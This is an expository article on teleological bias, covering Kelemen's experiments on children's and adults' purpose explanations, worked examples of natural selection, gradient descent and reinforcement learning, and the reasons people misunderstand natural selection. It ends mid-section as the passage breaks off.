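# Purpose bias, natural selection and how people understand machine training

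## Purpose, natural selection and machine training: the basic ideas

Teleology is the practice of explaining things by their purposes. People do it rightly about clocks and door handles. They also do it about things that have no purpose, and about things whose usefulness has a different source from the one they suppose. Three ordinary answers illustrate this:

- Rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them. American schoolchildren chose answers of this kind more often than adults did when Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, put them to both.
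- Giraffes grew long necks because they needed them. Change in response to need turns up in study after study of students' beliefs about evolution that Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, reviewed.
- Chatbots follow rules that programmers wrote. A third of 2,301 American adults gave this account of how AI systems learn to write in a survey of August 2025, according to *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

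These answers raise the question of where a thing's purpose lies, if it has one, when it looks made for a purpose or acts as if it has a goal. The rock has no purpose. A long neck may well be useful to a giraffe, but the need for it did not bring it about. People built the chatbot with purposes in mind, but they did not write the rules by which it picks its words. To answer the question properly, a reader needs to know how natural selection and machine training work, because both can produce things that look designed, and they do so by repeating a simple step many times.

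### Two ways of saying what a thing is for

A teleological explanation explains why something exists or happens by what it is for. In everyday speech it usually contains a phrase such as "in order to" or "so that". Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, gives three answers to the question "Why do we have a heart?" An evolutionary answer is that ancestors with hearts had an advantage, so hearts became common. A developmental answer is that certain cells in the growing body turned into heart muscle. The teleological answer is that we have a heart in order to pump blood.

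Biologists have long distrusted the teleological answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists the biologist Ernst Mayr's reasons for this distrust. Such an answer may imply a special life force, make a later effect (pumping) the cause of an earlier event (the arrival of hearts), conflict with mechanical explanation, or attribute a mind to something that has none.

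Kampourakis thinks that these worries apply to some teleological explanations and not to others, depending on the history behind the words "in order to". In a design-based explanation, the thing exists because someone intended it to do what it does. This is correct for a corkscrew but wrong for organisms, where the explanation comes in two versions. Suppose a population of green and brown beetles lives on brown ground, and after some generations all the beetles are brown. One design-based answer is that God or Nature turned the green beetles brown to hide them from birds. Another is that the beetles turned brown because they needed to hide. The second answer, like the giraffe answer, mentions no outside designer but still treats a need as if it could cause the change that meets it.

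Natural selection can explain a trait by what it does, if doing it caused the trait to spread. Birds ate the green beetles, which were easy to see, while some of the brown ones survived and bred. The brown colour is present in the population because it hid the beetles, so it is fair to say that they are brown in order to hide, even though nobody intended it. The philosopher Larry Wright described the general pattern in the 1970s. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. This pattern separates real functions from lucky uses. For example, holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because it is not the reason people have them.

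Another philosopher, Robert Cummins, objected that things do not evolve because of their functions. He argued that competing versions of a trait usually have the same function, so the function cannot explain why one version won. Every heart pumps, for example, and what matters is that some pump better. This is a fair correction to imprecise claims about hearts, but it applies less well to the beetles, because brown hides a beetle on brown ground and green does not, and that difference affected which beetles survived. Kampourakis accepts that some useful features have no history of selection behind them. He still recommends the selection-based reading for teaching, because students who lack it tend to explain features as the result of design.

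He calls that tendency the design stance, which means treating a thing as made by someone for a purpose. It need not involve religion, and a person can take it before having any theory of who the maker was. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the wording alone whether an answer is mistaken. "Eagles have wings in order to fly" is correct if the speaker is thinking of selection but incorrect if the speaker is thinking of a plan or a need, so the researcher has to ask a further question to find out which.

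### One generation of natural selection

Natural selection needs very little to get started. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, given here in a slightly different order:

1. Variation. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Inheritance. Offspring tend to resemble their parents in the differences that affect reproduction.
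3. Differential reproduction. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.

Lewontin argued that the population will change while these conditions hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance. He also did not require the competition for scarce resources that had led Darwin to the idea. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

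The conditions also do not require anything that could have needs. Lewontin describes laboratory experiments in which an enzyme copied molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Mistakes in copying produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that interfered with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. With the substance, one molecule of the original type would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, and one molecule of the variant would become nearly one and a half million.

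A single generation is easy to work through. Take a population of 1,000 individuals in which 100 belong to type A and 900 to type B, so that A has a share of 10%. Individuals of type A leave 1.1 offspring each on average, and individuals of type B leave 1.0. (Biologists call this average the type's fitness.) Each parent dies after reproducing, and the offspring are exact copies. The next generation then holds 110 of type A and 900 of type B, 1,010 in all, and the share of A is 110/1,010, or about 10.9%. In general, if p is the share of A, and a and b are the fitnesses of the two types, the new share is

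p′ = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Type A gains less than one percentage point in one generation, but the gains accumulate. The next generation starts from 10.9%, and the one after that from 11.9%. If the fitnesses stay the same, type A reaches about half the population after 23 generations and about 90% after 46.

The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* presents this formula as the simplest model of selection but cautions that it is an idealization. Inheritance is noisy, and the noise can matter. If taller individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring tend to be a little shorter than their parents, the two effects can cancel out and leave the population unchanged, even though it meets all three conditions. Meeting the conditions usually leads to evolutionary change but doesn't guarantee it.

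In the example, the proportions of the types changed even though no individual changed type, which is why biologists say that populations, rather than individual organisms, evolve. People can easily miss this if they hold an essentialist view of species, the belief that all members of a species share an inner nature, so that the differences among them seem like unimportant departures from the true form. On that view, there are no meaningful differences for selection to act on, and giraffes can get longer necks only if every giraffe grows one.

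The example also leaves out where type A came from. New variants come from mutations, which are chance errors in copying genetic material. Gregory stresses that mutations occur whether or not they will be helpful. Selection only sorts the variants that mutation supplies, but over many rounds the two can produce a complex organ that no single mutation could have produced. When a helpful variant has become common, the next mutations occur mostly in individuals that already carry it, so further improvements can build on it. Gregory compares the result to a ratchet. The botanist Hugo de Vries concluded in 1906 that selection, because it only sorts, was a mere sieve with no part in producing anything new. That would be right if the sorting happened only once.

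The formula contains only this generation's share and this generation's fitnesses, so future conditions cannot affect selection now. A trait that lowers reproduction today will tend to become rarer, even if it would have saved the population from a drought in a hundred years. Adaptations fit the conditions in which earlier generations lived.

### How training changes a machine

A modern AI model is a fixed calculation with a very large set of adjustable numbers. Programmers write the calculation but do not choose the values of the numbers, which start out more or less random. Training adjusts the numbers, using a quantity called the training objective to determine how to change them. The objective is either a loss to reduce or a reward to increase.

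The commonest procedure is gradient descent, which changes a model's numbers by small steps in the direction that lowers its error. For a model with a single number w, the rule is

w ← w − η·dL/dw

Here L is the loss, and dL/dw is its slope, or how steeply the loss rises as w increases. The Greek letter η (eta) is the step size, and the arrow means "replace w by". The rule lowers w if the loss rises as w increases, and raises w if the loss falls.

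Suppose the loss is L = (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3, and training starts at w = 0 with η = 0.1. The slope is 2(w − 3). At w = 0 the slope is −6, so the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. At w = 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the next value is 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08. Over these two steps, the loss falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after twenty steps w is about 2.97.

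In this small example, somebody knew the answer in advance and wrote the 3 into the loss, but nobody knows the answer in advance for a language model. In the first and longest stage of its training, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The rule then adjusts billions of numbers, each according to its own slope. The people training the model know what they are measuring, but they don't know which values will give a low loss or how a model with those values will handle language. Companies also write guidelines for how a chatbot should behave and use them in later stages of training, but the guidelines still affect the model through more adjustments to the same numbers.

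Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they are followed by higher reward. It suits tasks where no one can supply the right answer but someone can score the result, such as playing a game. The trained system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A common kind is the softmax policy, which gives each action a number called a logit. An action's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each action's logit. Raising an action's logit relative to the others makes that action more likely.

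Take a policy with two actions. It picks the first with probability 0.9, for a reward of 0, and the second with probability 0.1, for a reward of 1. Its average reward is therefore 0.1. A policy-gradient step moves each logit in the direction that raises the average reward. The expected change in a logit is

step size × probability of the action × (reward of the action − average reward)

With a step size of 1, the first logit changes by 0.9 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.09, and the second by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = +0.09. The gap between the two logits shrinks from about 2.20 to about 2.02, which raises the second action's probability from 10% to about 11.7%. After eight such steps, the probability is about 60%.

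Those figures are averages. Training changes the logits only after the system tries an action and receives a reward. In the simplest version of the method, a trial that earns a reward of 0 changes nothing, so nine trials in ten leave the policy as it was. The tenth moves the logits by −0.9 and +0.9, which averages to the same −0.09 and +0.09 per trial. An action that the system never tries has no effect on its training, however high the reward would have been.

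Neither update takes its future effects into account. Gradient descent bases each step on the slope at the current value of w, regardless of where the step will land. If η is 1 instead of 0.1 in the example above, the rule moves w from 0 to 6, then back to 0, and so on without end. Reinforcement learning assigns credit after a game, from the recorded result, though it can look more far-sighted because early moves in a long game get credit for a win that came much later. Some methods add a forecast of later reward, but that forecast comes from rewards in earlier trials.

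Natural selection, gradient descent and reinforcement learning are all optimizers in the broad sense that they repeatedly favour what scores better on some measure, with or without foresight. (For a loss, lower is better.) An engineer who tests one bridge design after another is an optimizer with foresight. An optimizer need not find the best possible result, and evolution often falls well short of it. Optimizers can also differ in other respects. In the machine training examples above, there is a single model rather than a population, and nothing reproduces.

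### Where a purpose can sit

With the processes in view, it is possible to give a more exact answer to the question of where a purpose comes from. There are three places where one may sit:

- in the people who set up a process, who want something from it;
- in the process, if it works towards an end and takes its steps for the sake of that end;
- in the product, if the thing that comes out of the process pursues ends of its own.

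A purpose in one of these places does not imply a purpose in the others. Organisms are the clearest example. Natural selection has no goal, and nobody set it up to produce hawks, but a hawk does have goals. It follows a vole, turns when the vole turns, and tries again if it misses.

In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines meant simply "purpose controlled by feed-back", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A warm-blooded animal keeping its temperature steady is an example. The biologist Jacques Monod later concluded that feedback explains how an organism behaves purposefully, while natural selection explains why organisms with such feedback exist. Philosophers have since mostly given up the feedback theory in its original form, but Monod's distinction does not depend on it. On any account of what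 a goal is, a hawk's goals are a separate topic from the process that produced hawks.

The table applies the distinction to five cases.

| Case | Purpose in the people who set up the process? | Purpose in the process? | Purpose in the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pointy rock | Nobody set it up | No | No |
| A hammer | Yes | Yes, the maker works towards it | No, though the hammer is for something |
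| A hawk | Nobody set it up | No | Yes |
| A sheepdog | Yes, the breeder's | Only in the breeder's choices | Yes, the dog's own |
| A trained AI model | Yes, the developers' | No | Disputed, and may differ between models |

The word "purpose" causes trouble because it can mean what something was made for or what it is trying to do. A hammer has a purpose only in the first sense, since its maker meant it to drive nails but it does not try to drive them. A sheepdog has both kinds of purpose, and they can differ. The breeder may want an animal to sell, while the dog wants to chase sheep.

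This distinction helps identify two kinds of mistake. Over-attribution is seeing a purpose that isn't there, in any of the three places. Under-detection is failing to notice optimization or the goals it produces. Someone who thinks evolution is trying to improve giraffes over-attributes, by assigning a goal to the process. Someone who concludes that hawks have no goals because evolution has none under-detects, by applying a fact about the process to its product.

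A single answer can both over-attribute purpose and overlook an optimizer. Someone who thinks that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them wrongly treats the need as a cause, and overlooks the sorting of variants that produced the long necks. Someone who thinks that programmers wrote a chatbot's rules is right that people had purposes, but wrongly assumes that they specified the chatbot's behaviour, and overlooks the optimizer that came between their purposes and the result. The answer about rocks only over-attributes purpose, since there is no hidden optimizer to overlook.

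The last column of the table makes the mistakes harder to identify for AI models. A user who says that a chatbot wants to please may be seeing a goal that is not there, or may have noticed one that training produced without anyone writing it in. The update rule cannot settle which. Gradient descent only lowers a number, but natural selection only changes proportions, and it produced animals with goals, such as hawks. This does not show that a given model has goals, but a lack of purpose in its training cannot rule them out, so the evidence has to come from the model.

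Psychologists disagree about how far people over-attribute purpose. Kelemen holds that people, especially children, attribute purpose to objects of every kind, including non-living natural things such as clouds and mountains. She calls this promiscuous teleology. She calls the rival view, which she traces to the psychologist Frank Keil, selective teleology. On that view, people attribute purpose mainly to artefacts and the parts of living things from an early age. Both views predict that educated adults will be selective, but they differ on whether young children think a rock has a purpose before anyone has explained how rocks form.

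## How readily people see purpose in nature

Psychologists have mostly tested promiscuous and selective teleology by counting how many statements about purpose people accept. They have tested adults as well as children, partly to find out whether any early belief in purpose survives education. The counts are fairly consistent across experiments. It is harder to tell what people believe when they accept such a statement, and much of the disagreement is about this.

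### Kelemen's account of the bias

Looking for a purpose is often sensible. Kelemen (1999) notes in an overview that adults who come across an unfamiliar tool, or a strange part on an animal, usually ask what it is for. The answer helps explain why the thing is there and what it is likely to do. She argues that young children expect everything to have a purpose.

Kelemen's explanation begins in infancy. By about 12 months, babies expect people and animals to act towards goals, and they notice that people use objects to reach those goals. Most of the lifeless objects around a baby are artefacts such as spoons and nappies, which are there because somebody wants to use them. Kelemen suggests that children later assume things nobody made are also there to be used. A child who wants to know why rivers exist, and has never heard how they form, may guess that rivers have water in them so that people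 can swim, just as cups have handles so that people can drink from them.

Preschoolers know that people make chairs but not mountains. Kelemen thinks that children who see purpose in nature credit natural things to some other maker, whom they may not picture in detail. In research she cites, the psychologist Margaret Evans offered American children several accounts of where natural objects came from. Six- to eight-year-olds were most likely to favour God as the maker, whether their families were non-religious or Christian fundamentalist.

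Adults have also seen purpose in nature when they had no better explanation. Before most people had heard of Newton's physics or Darwin's theory, Western writers commonly described rivers, climates and landforms as parts of a plan to meet the needs of people and other living things. If Kelemen is right, people do not outgrow the bias. They become more selective as they learn physical explanations, and they may go back to purpose when they lack one or cannot use it.

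### What children choose

In *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, Kelemen (1999) used a puppet to ask 16 children aged four and five, and 16 undergraduates, what various things were for. The experimenter told the children that the puppet sometimes asked silly questions that had no answer, and that they should tell him when he did. They practised on examples such as where to switch on a dog. The puppet then asked about the things shown in 22 photographs, and about a part of each one. The children's most common answers were that clouds were for rain, mountains for climbing and lions for walking. Only five of the 16 children ever called a question silly. The adults gave purposes for clocks, pockets and beaks, but generally said that lions and mountains had none.

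A child who says that a lion is for walking may only mean that lions walk. To test this, Kelemen ran a second experiment with 24 children and 24 undergraduates. The experimenter sharpened a pencil and explained that the tip was made for writing, whereas the shavings were just there, even if somebody could find a use for them. She then showed a series of pictures and described two characters arguing about each one. One character said that a tiger, for example, was made for something and that this was why it was here. The other agreed that a tiger could do many things and that people could look at it in a zoo, but denied that it was made for any of them. For icebergs and clouds, the children sided with "made for something" in 73% of trials and the adults in 33%. For the part of a mountain that sticks up, the figures were 83% and 12%.

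Perhaps the children understood "for" differently. In a third experiment, Kelemen told 32 children and 32 adults stories about invented objects and imaginary animals. In one story, a man made a device to stretch his clothes, and it later exercised a woman's bad back. Some people heard that she fell on it once by accident, others that she chose to use it every day. Most children, like most adults, answered that the device was for stretching clothes. Children chose the other answer most often when the woman used the device deliberately every day, in 39% of those trials, against 13% for adults. Kelemen found no statistically reliable difference between the age groups, but only eight children heard each version, so she could easily have missed one. The experiment shows that preschoolers can distinguish what a maker intended from what later happens to an object.

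The study of pointy rocks used older children and a different question. It tested 16 children at each of three ages, about seven, eight and ten, and 16 undergraduates. Each participant saw pictures of four prehistoric animals and of four lifeless things from the places where they lived: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. The experimenter asked why each thing was as it was and offered two answers, one physical and one based on purpose. The physical answer for the rock was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. For the purpose answer, some participants heard that the rock was pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on it and smash it, which Kelemen calls a self-serving purpose. Others heard that it was pointy so that animals could scratch themselves, which she calls a social purpose.

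Kelemen then repeated the study with new participants, who first heard a short lesson on how water vapour cools and collects into clouds. The experimenter told them to think like scientists. In *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, Kelemen (2003) gave this version to 48 children at two primary schools in West London. The table shows how often people chose a purpose for the non-living things in each experiment. Each London figure averages the results for the two kinds of purpose.

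| Task | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Icebergs and clouds "made for something" | 73% at ages 4 and 5 | 33% |
| Rocks, pond, sand and stone, no lesson | 71% at 7, 75% at 8, 57% at 10 | 11% |
| The same, after the lesson on clouds | 68% at 7, 72% at 8, 44% at 10 | 11% |
| The same, after the lesson, in London | 60% at 7, 63% at 8, 56% at 10 | Not tested |

Every task offered two answers, so a child who guessed would choose a purpose half the time. American seven- and eight-year-olds chose purposes much more often than that. The ten-year-olds who heard the lesson chose them close to half the time, although a direct comparison of the two American versions showed no reliable effect of the lesson at any age.

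Kelemen chose Britain because it resembles the United States in language and schooling but is much less religious. In the surveys she cites, 48% of Americans and 20% of British people attended a religious service at least once a month. If American children choose purposes only because they hear so much about a divine plan, British children should choose fewer. Overall, the London children chose a purpose for non-living things in 59% of trials and the American children in 61%, so religious talk is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the London seven- and eight-year-olds chose purposes eight or nine percentage points less often than Americans of the same age. With 16 children in a group, that difference could be due to chance or to a real but modest effect of culture.

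In the rock study, the experimenter introduced each thing as part of an animal's surroundings, which may have suggested that its purpose had to do with the animal. Kelemen removed these references and tested 23 more American children aged seven and eight. They still chose purposes for the non-living things in over 70% of trials. About half of them had also heard how a scientist would answer a similar question: clouds have fluffy parts because drops of water build up in one place, not so that the cloud can float easily. Counting the questions about animals as well, those children chose purpose answers 77% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. The groups are too small to show that the extra instruction increased purpose answers, but it plainly didn't reduce them.

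### The case for selective teleology

Keil gives young children more credit. He thinks they know from very early on that a living thing's parts do something useful for it. Rocks and emeralds have no obvious working parts or purpose, so children either never think of them this way or quickly learn not to.

Kelemen describes the evidence for this view. In one experiment, Keil showed children a plant or an emerald and asked why it was green. The choices were that being green "helps there be more of them", or that tiny parts mixed together to give the colour. Second graders, aged about eight, preferred the first answer for plants and the second for emeralds. Kindergarten children leaned the same way, but not reliably. Keil also found that three-year-olds thought a barb on a rose served the rose, while a barb on barbed wire served someone else. Keil and Ken Springer asked preschoolers about an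 animal born with an unusual feature, such as a white stomach. The children were more likely to expect its young to inherit the feature if it kept the animal healthy than if it kept the animal happy.

Kelemen mainly objects to the wording of the emerald experiment. People say that something "helps there be more" of a plant, but rarely of a stone, so the children may have matched the phrase to the living thing without considering purpose. She therefore used the neutral "so that" in her own studies, and the preference for physical explanations of stones disappeared. Her objection seems right, which leaves Keil without good evidence that young children exclude non-living things. Her experiments provide a good deal of evidence that children see purpose in them too.

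His claim about living things has better support, some of it from Kelemen's own results. Her preschoolers gave purposes to 87% of the body parts they were asked about but only 56% of the whole living things. When asked about animals' body parts, the London eight-year-olds chose purposes that helped the animal itself in 80% of trials and purposes that helped other animals in only 33%. A child who thought of an animal simply as something made for use would have no reason to make that distinction, since people make most artefacts to benefit someone else.

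Children could therefore have an early grasp of biological function, as Keil thinks, and still see purposes in rocks, as Kelemen found. Kelemen notes that Keil later suggested that people learn through experience to reserve purpose for living things and artefacts. If that is his view, the two may agree that young children apply purpose widely, and disagree only about where the habit comes from. Experiments that count purpose answers cannot settle whether children extend the idea from artefacts such as spoons to natural things such as rivers, as Kelemen proposes, or start with a general readiness to see function that does not come from artefacts.

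### Adults under time pressure

If schooling hides the bias without removing it, the bias should reappear when adults have no time to think. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, tested this by asking undergraduates to judge statements as good or bad explanations. Some statements gave natural things a purpose that science does not recognise, for example that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. Students who had to answer quickly accepted more of these than students who could take their time. To check whether hurrying simply made students careless, the researchers also included false statements that mentioned no purpose, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". The hurried students did no worse on those.

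Physical scientists are a harder test of purpose bias because they know the physical explanations and reject purpose in their own work. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave them a similar task. The 80 scientists worked at research universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT, according to *The Natural Design Default* (2013), an article in the Boston University magazine *Bostonia*. Those who answered under time pressure accepted more unwarranted purpose statements than those who had no time limit, but they remained accurate on the control statements. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer purpose statements than undergraduates did.

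Long education in any field, not just physics or chemistry, apparently reduces the tendency to accept purpose statements somewhat. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a follow-up in which humanities academics also accepted more of these statements under time pressure, but fewer than college students and no more than the scientists. People who become academics may also have been more reflective to begin with.

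Boston University's *Even Scientists Look for Purpose in Nature, BU Psychologist Concludes* describes the result as a "deep-seated belief" that the scientists cannot escape. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that scientists wrongly accept purpose explanations more often when they hurry. They rejected these explanations when they had time to consider them, and most people would count a considered answer as better evidence of belief than a hurried one. The scientists might make this mistake because an old belief has survived their training, or because purpose statements are easy to take in and sound right at first.

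Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) review findings that people accept purpose explanations more often when they answer quickly, and that people who reflect less also accept them more. They take this as a sign that such explanations may require less thought. An explanation that takes less thought is not necessarily a belief held since childhood. For example, someone may find it easier to judge whether warmth is good for living things than to recall why the sun radiates heat, and answer the easier question by mistake.

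The statement about the sun poses a further difficulty because part of it is true. Warmth does nurture life, and the statement is false only because it presents a consequence of sunlight as the reason for it. A hurried reader could recognise the true part and miss the word "because". The control statement about hills contains no comparable truth, since freezing floodwater has nothing to do with hills. A better control would present a real consequence as a reason without mentioning any benefit, for example "fires burn because they leave ash". If hurried people accepted that too, they would be confusing causes with consequences in general. If they rejected it but still accepted the statement about the sun, the evidence for a bias towards purpose would be considerably stronger.

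### Schooling, culture and Alzheimer's disease

Children in the United States and Britain go to school as they get older, so a study of them cannot easily show whether age or schooling makes them more selective about purpose explanations. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) addressed this by studying adults from Romania's Romani minority. If age were enough, adults with little schooling would reject a purpose for rocks as firmly as American undergraduates do. The evidence favours schooling. The philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz list little formal education, time pressure and Alzheimer's disease among the conditions that make purpose explanations more common.

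This supports Kelemen's claim that adults give up purpose explanations when they learn other ones. It does not show that the unschooled view is natural and that schooling adds another view to it. Adults who have not been to school have still learned from their families, work and religion, and they may have learned purposes for natural things that way. Schools also teach people to look for the answer a teacher would accept, so an adult with years of schooling may recognise "bits of stuff piled up" as the scientific answer without knowing anything about rocks.

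To show that the bias is part of human nature, researchers need to find it in places that do not share a Western history. Rottman (2017) makes this argument for studying China, whose philosophical and religious traditions differ radically from those of Europe and America. Britain is a weaker test because it has so much in common with the United States.

Religion may influence how readily adults see purpose in nature. Three online experiments tested this tendency in non-religious people in the United States and Finland. Participants looked at pictures of natural phenomena and judged whether some being had purposefully made them. They answered yes more often when they had to respond quickly, although they did well on the control pictures. So rejecting religion does not remove the tendency. However, participants who thought of nature itself as a kind of agent were more likely to answer yes.

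People with Alzheimer's disease once had the knowledge that young children lack, so their greater acceptance of purpose explanations fits the idea that these explanations remain available throughout life and return when other knowledge fails. But the disease can damage both knowledge and the ability to hold back a first response. Patients may accept more purposes because they have forgotten how rain forms, which would make them similar to Kelemen's schoolchildren, or because they still know but cannot hold back the first answer that comes to mind, which would make them more like the hurried scientists. Greater acceptance alone does not show which of these has happened, or that patients believe in a designer.

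### What accepting a purpose statement shows

Kelemen considered three explanations for the children's answers in the rock study. The children might have treated the questions as a storytelling game, but she thought this unlikely because they took the task seriously and gave similar answers after a science lesson. They might have a habit of explaining things by purpose when asked, without otherwise thinking of rocks as useful objects. Or they might really see nature as a collection of things made to do a job, so that a river too dirty for animals to drink from would seem broken in the way a refrigerator can be. She left it to later research to decide between the last two explanations.

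The psychologists bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin propose a relational account, in which a person who says that clouds are for raining is describing an ecological relation. Clouds give rain, and other things depend on it. The word "for" indicates the cloud's place among those things and implies nothing about how the cloud came to exist, including whether anyone made it.

Several of Kelemen's results fit this account well. In the puppet experiment, adults gave plants a purpose in 66% of cases, more often than the children did, and tended to say that plants produce oxygen. Few of them can have meant that someone put plants there to supply air. Ten-year-olds who had no lesson on clouds chose social purposes for non-living things in 69% of trials and self-serving ones in 44%. Kelemen suggests that popular ideas about ecology may have influenced them. The answer choices in the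 rock study also favour this account, because the physical answers never mention any other living thing. A child who thinks the interesting fact about a pointy rock is what animals do with it can only choose the purpose answer.

The relational account fits the youngest schoolchildren in the same study less well. Seven-year-olds chose self-serving purposes for non-living things in 78% of trials and social purposes in 63%. They were especially willing to say that rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't smash them, or that sand was grainy so that it wouldn't blow away. In these answers, the rock or the sand has an interest in its own survival, which is closer to thinking of it as alive than to describing its place in an ecosystem.

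The relational account also does not easily explain how children responded to the argument about what things are "made for". The character who denied that a tiger was made for anything still agreed that it could do things and that people could look at it. Children could have sided with this character, accepting those relations but rejecting the purpose, but they usually did not. However, the character also called the other view silly and never suggested that what an iceberg or a cloud does might matter to anything else. Children who thought rain was important may have sided with the character who seemed to take it seriously. A clearer test would add a third character who says that nobody made the cloud for anything, but that plants and animals depend on its rain.

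The adults' answers in that experiment show how much the wording matters. In the earlier experiment, adults had generally denied that a lion was for anything. When a similar group of undergraduates had to choose between "made for something" and "not made for anything", they chose "made for something" for 69% of living things. Kelemen suspects that some of them did not want to deny that life has value, and conversations afterwards suggested that the question had touched on religious beliefs. If educated adults can interpret the question that way, researchers cannot assume that four-year-olds understand it only as intended.

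Statements about animals are even harder to interpret, because the same words can express a correct idea about selection or a mistaken one about plans or needs. This ambiguity matters for evolution because Kelemen (2012) places a belief about useful traits at the core of many students' errors about natural selection. Rocks and clouds have no history of selection that could make such statements correct, so researchers have good reason to use them to measure over-attribution of purpose.

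De Smedt and De Cruz question whether "promiscuous" is a fair description of the bias. They draw on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have to investigate living things as if they had purposes, because the way to find out how an organism works is to ask what its parts are for. Assuming a purpose guides the investigation without implying anything about where the organism came from. Kant also argued that some illusions persist in people who know better. The rising moon looks large even to an astronomer, who is not deceived by it. Similarly, a scientist may find purpose explanations attractive without believing them.

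The comparison helps to explain how scientists can feel drawn to a statement that they would reject on reflection. The scientists also accepted more of the false statements when they hurried, as an astronomer might misjudge the moon's size at a glance. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people have to answer so quickly, and few people who wonder why the sun shines have to decide within seconds.

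### How strong the bias is

The setting of a question can matter as much as the time allowed to answer it. The adults who chose a purpose for rocks in only 11% of trials had the scientific answer in front of them, as in a quiz. Kelemen reports a different study in which college-educated adults wrote answers to open questions such as "Why do thunderstorms occur?" Americans gave purposes for 23% of non-living natural phenomena and British adults for 12%. For animals, the figures were 53% and 27%. The Americans rated themselves as more than twice as religious as the British did, and people who rated themselves as more religious gave more purpose answers.

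These adults were not rushed, so their answers probably reflect what they think better than a speeded test does. Most of them explained thunderstorms without mentioning a purpose, but a substantial minority of the Americans' answers included one. The difference between the two countries suggests that culture and religion affect the strength of the bias among adults more than one would expect from the studies of children.

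There is good evidence that children between about four and eight will accept a purpose for almost any kind of object, at least in the United States. British children show a somewhat weaker preference for purposes. These results contradict the strict form of selective teleology. By age ten the preference is weak or absent, and adults with many years of education mostly reject purposes for non-living things unless they have to answer quickly. There is less evidence that all these people think of nature as designed. That claim is most plausible for young children, who often say that God made natural things, and for adults whose religion teaches it. Many of the others may only be describing what a thing does or what depends on it, and an experimenter who records only that they agreed cannot distinguish this from a belief in design.

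## Why natural selection is misunderstood

Researchers can learn more from questions about natural selection than from questions about rocks and clouds. They can ask how a population of beetles came to be brown, and check whether the answer includes differences among the beetles, inheritance of those differences and unequal reproduction. Most people leave out at least one of these. Researchers agree these errors are very common, but have competing explanations for why people make them.

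### How common the errors are

Gregory tabulated about forty studies of how well people understand selection and adaptation, most from 1975 to 2009. He considers it quite ordinary for a study to find that fewer than one person in ten has a working understanding. The table gives some of the results he collected.

| People tested | Share who understood |
|---|---|
| 411 Grade 10 students, Greece | Under 10% |
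| 380 museum visitors, United States | 30% |
| 110 university students not majoring in biology, Michigan | 0–5% for the origin of new traits, 16–31% for the role of variation, 0–17% for changing proportions |
| 182 first-year biology majors, north-eastern United States | 3%, before their course |
| 150 first-year medical students, Australia | 10% soundly, 41% at least partly |
| 44 science teachers awaiting certification, New York | Under 50% |
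| 167 trainee teachers, New York | About 25% for the origin of variation, about 40% for survival and reproduction, under 20% for the rest |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers set different standards. The biology majors had to combine several ideas correctly to count as understanding selection, which partly explains why only 3% did. The share was much higher among second-year biology students in Spain, at between 31% and 59%. A group of 98 Greek students explained adaptation by natural selection in 2% to 40% of cases, depending on how much information the question gave them. Still, low scores recur across countries and decades, and many of the same misconceptions persist among the public, students, science teachers and medical students, according to a summary from the National Academies Press.

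The errors also often persist after teaching. Nehm and Reilly (2007), in *Biology Majors' Knowledge and Misconceptions of Natural Selection*, compared two classes after a year of college biology. When explaining evolution, 70% of students in the active-learning class and 86% in the traditionally taught class still relied on at least one misconception. Students with misconceptions may still have learned something, because one answer can contain both correct and incorrect ideas. The active-learning class had added several correct ones.

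Rejection of evolution cannot explain most of the low scores. More people accept that evolution happened than understand how selection works, and Gregory found that acceptance and understanding are at most weakly related among students, though some studies of teachers found a clearer link. *Understanding evolution* (2010), an article in the journal *Evolutionary Psychology*, describes misunderstanding as equally widespread among people who accept evolution and people who reject it. The Psychologist reports a test in which students who understood the theory were no more likely than the others to think it the best explanation of adaptation.

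Poor teaching is a more likely cause of the misunderstanding. Gregory reports that when researchers in Israel and Australia showed prospective teachers descriptions that credited organisms with purposes or human-like intentions, the teachers hardly objected to using them in class. Official sources contain similar mistakes. The US National Institutes of Health wrote on a website that microbes respond to a drug by changing their own genetic structure to resist it. In fact, a few bacteria are already resistant, the drug kills most of the others, and the resistant ones leave more descendants.

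Descriptions like this do harm, but they probably don't fully explain the misunderstanding. Students who receive correct instruction usually improve only modestly, and 1,200 first-year students in Louisiana scored about the same whether or not they were majoring in science. The people who write misleading textbooks and websites must also have got their ideas from somewhere. Each of the four main explanations is an attempt to identify what makes the wrong version easier to believe than the right one.

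### Where students' answers depart from the mechanism

*Are Humans Evolving?*, an account of a classroom discussion, gives examples of what students wrote in answer to its title. Four typical replies, in paraphrase, were:

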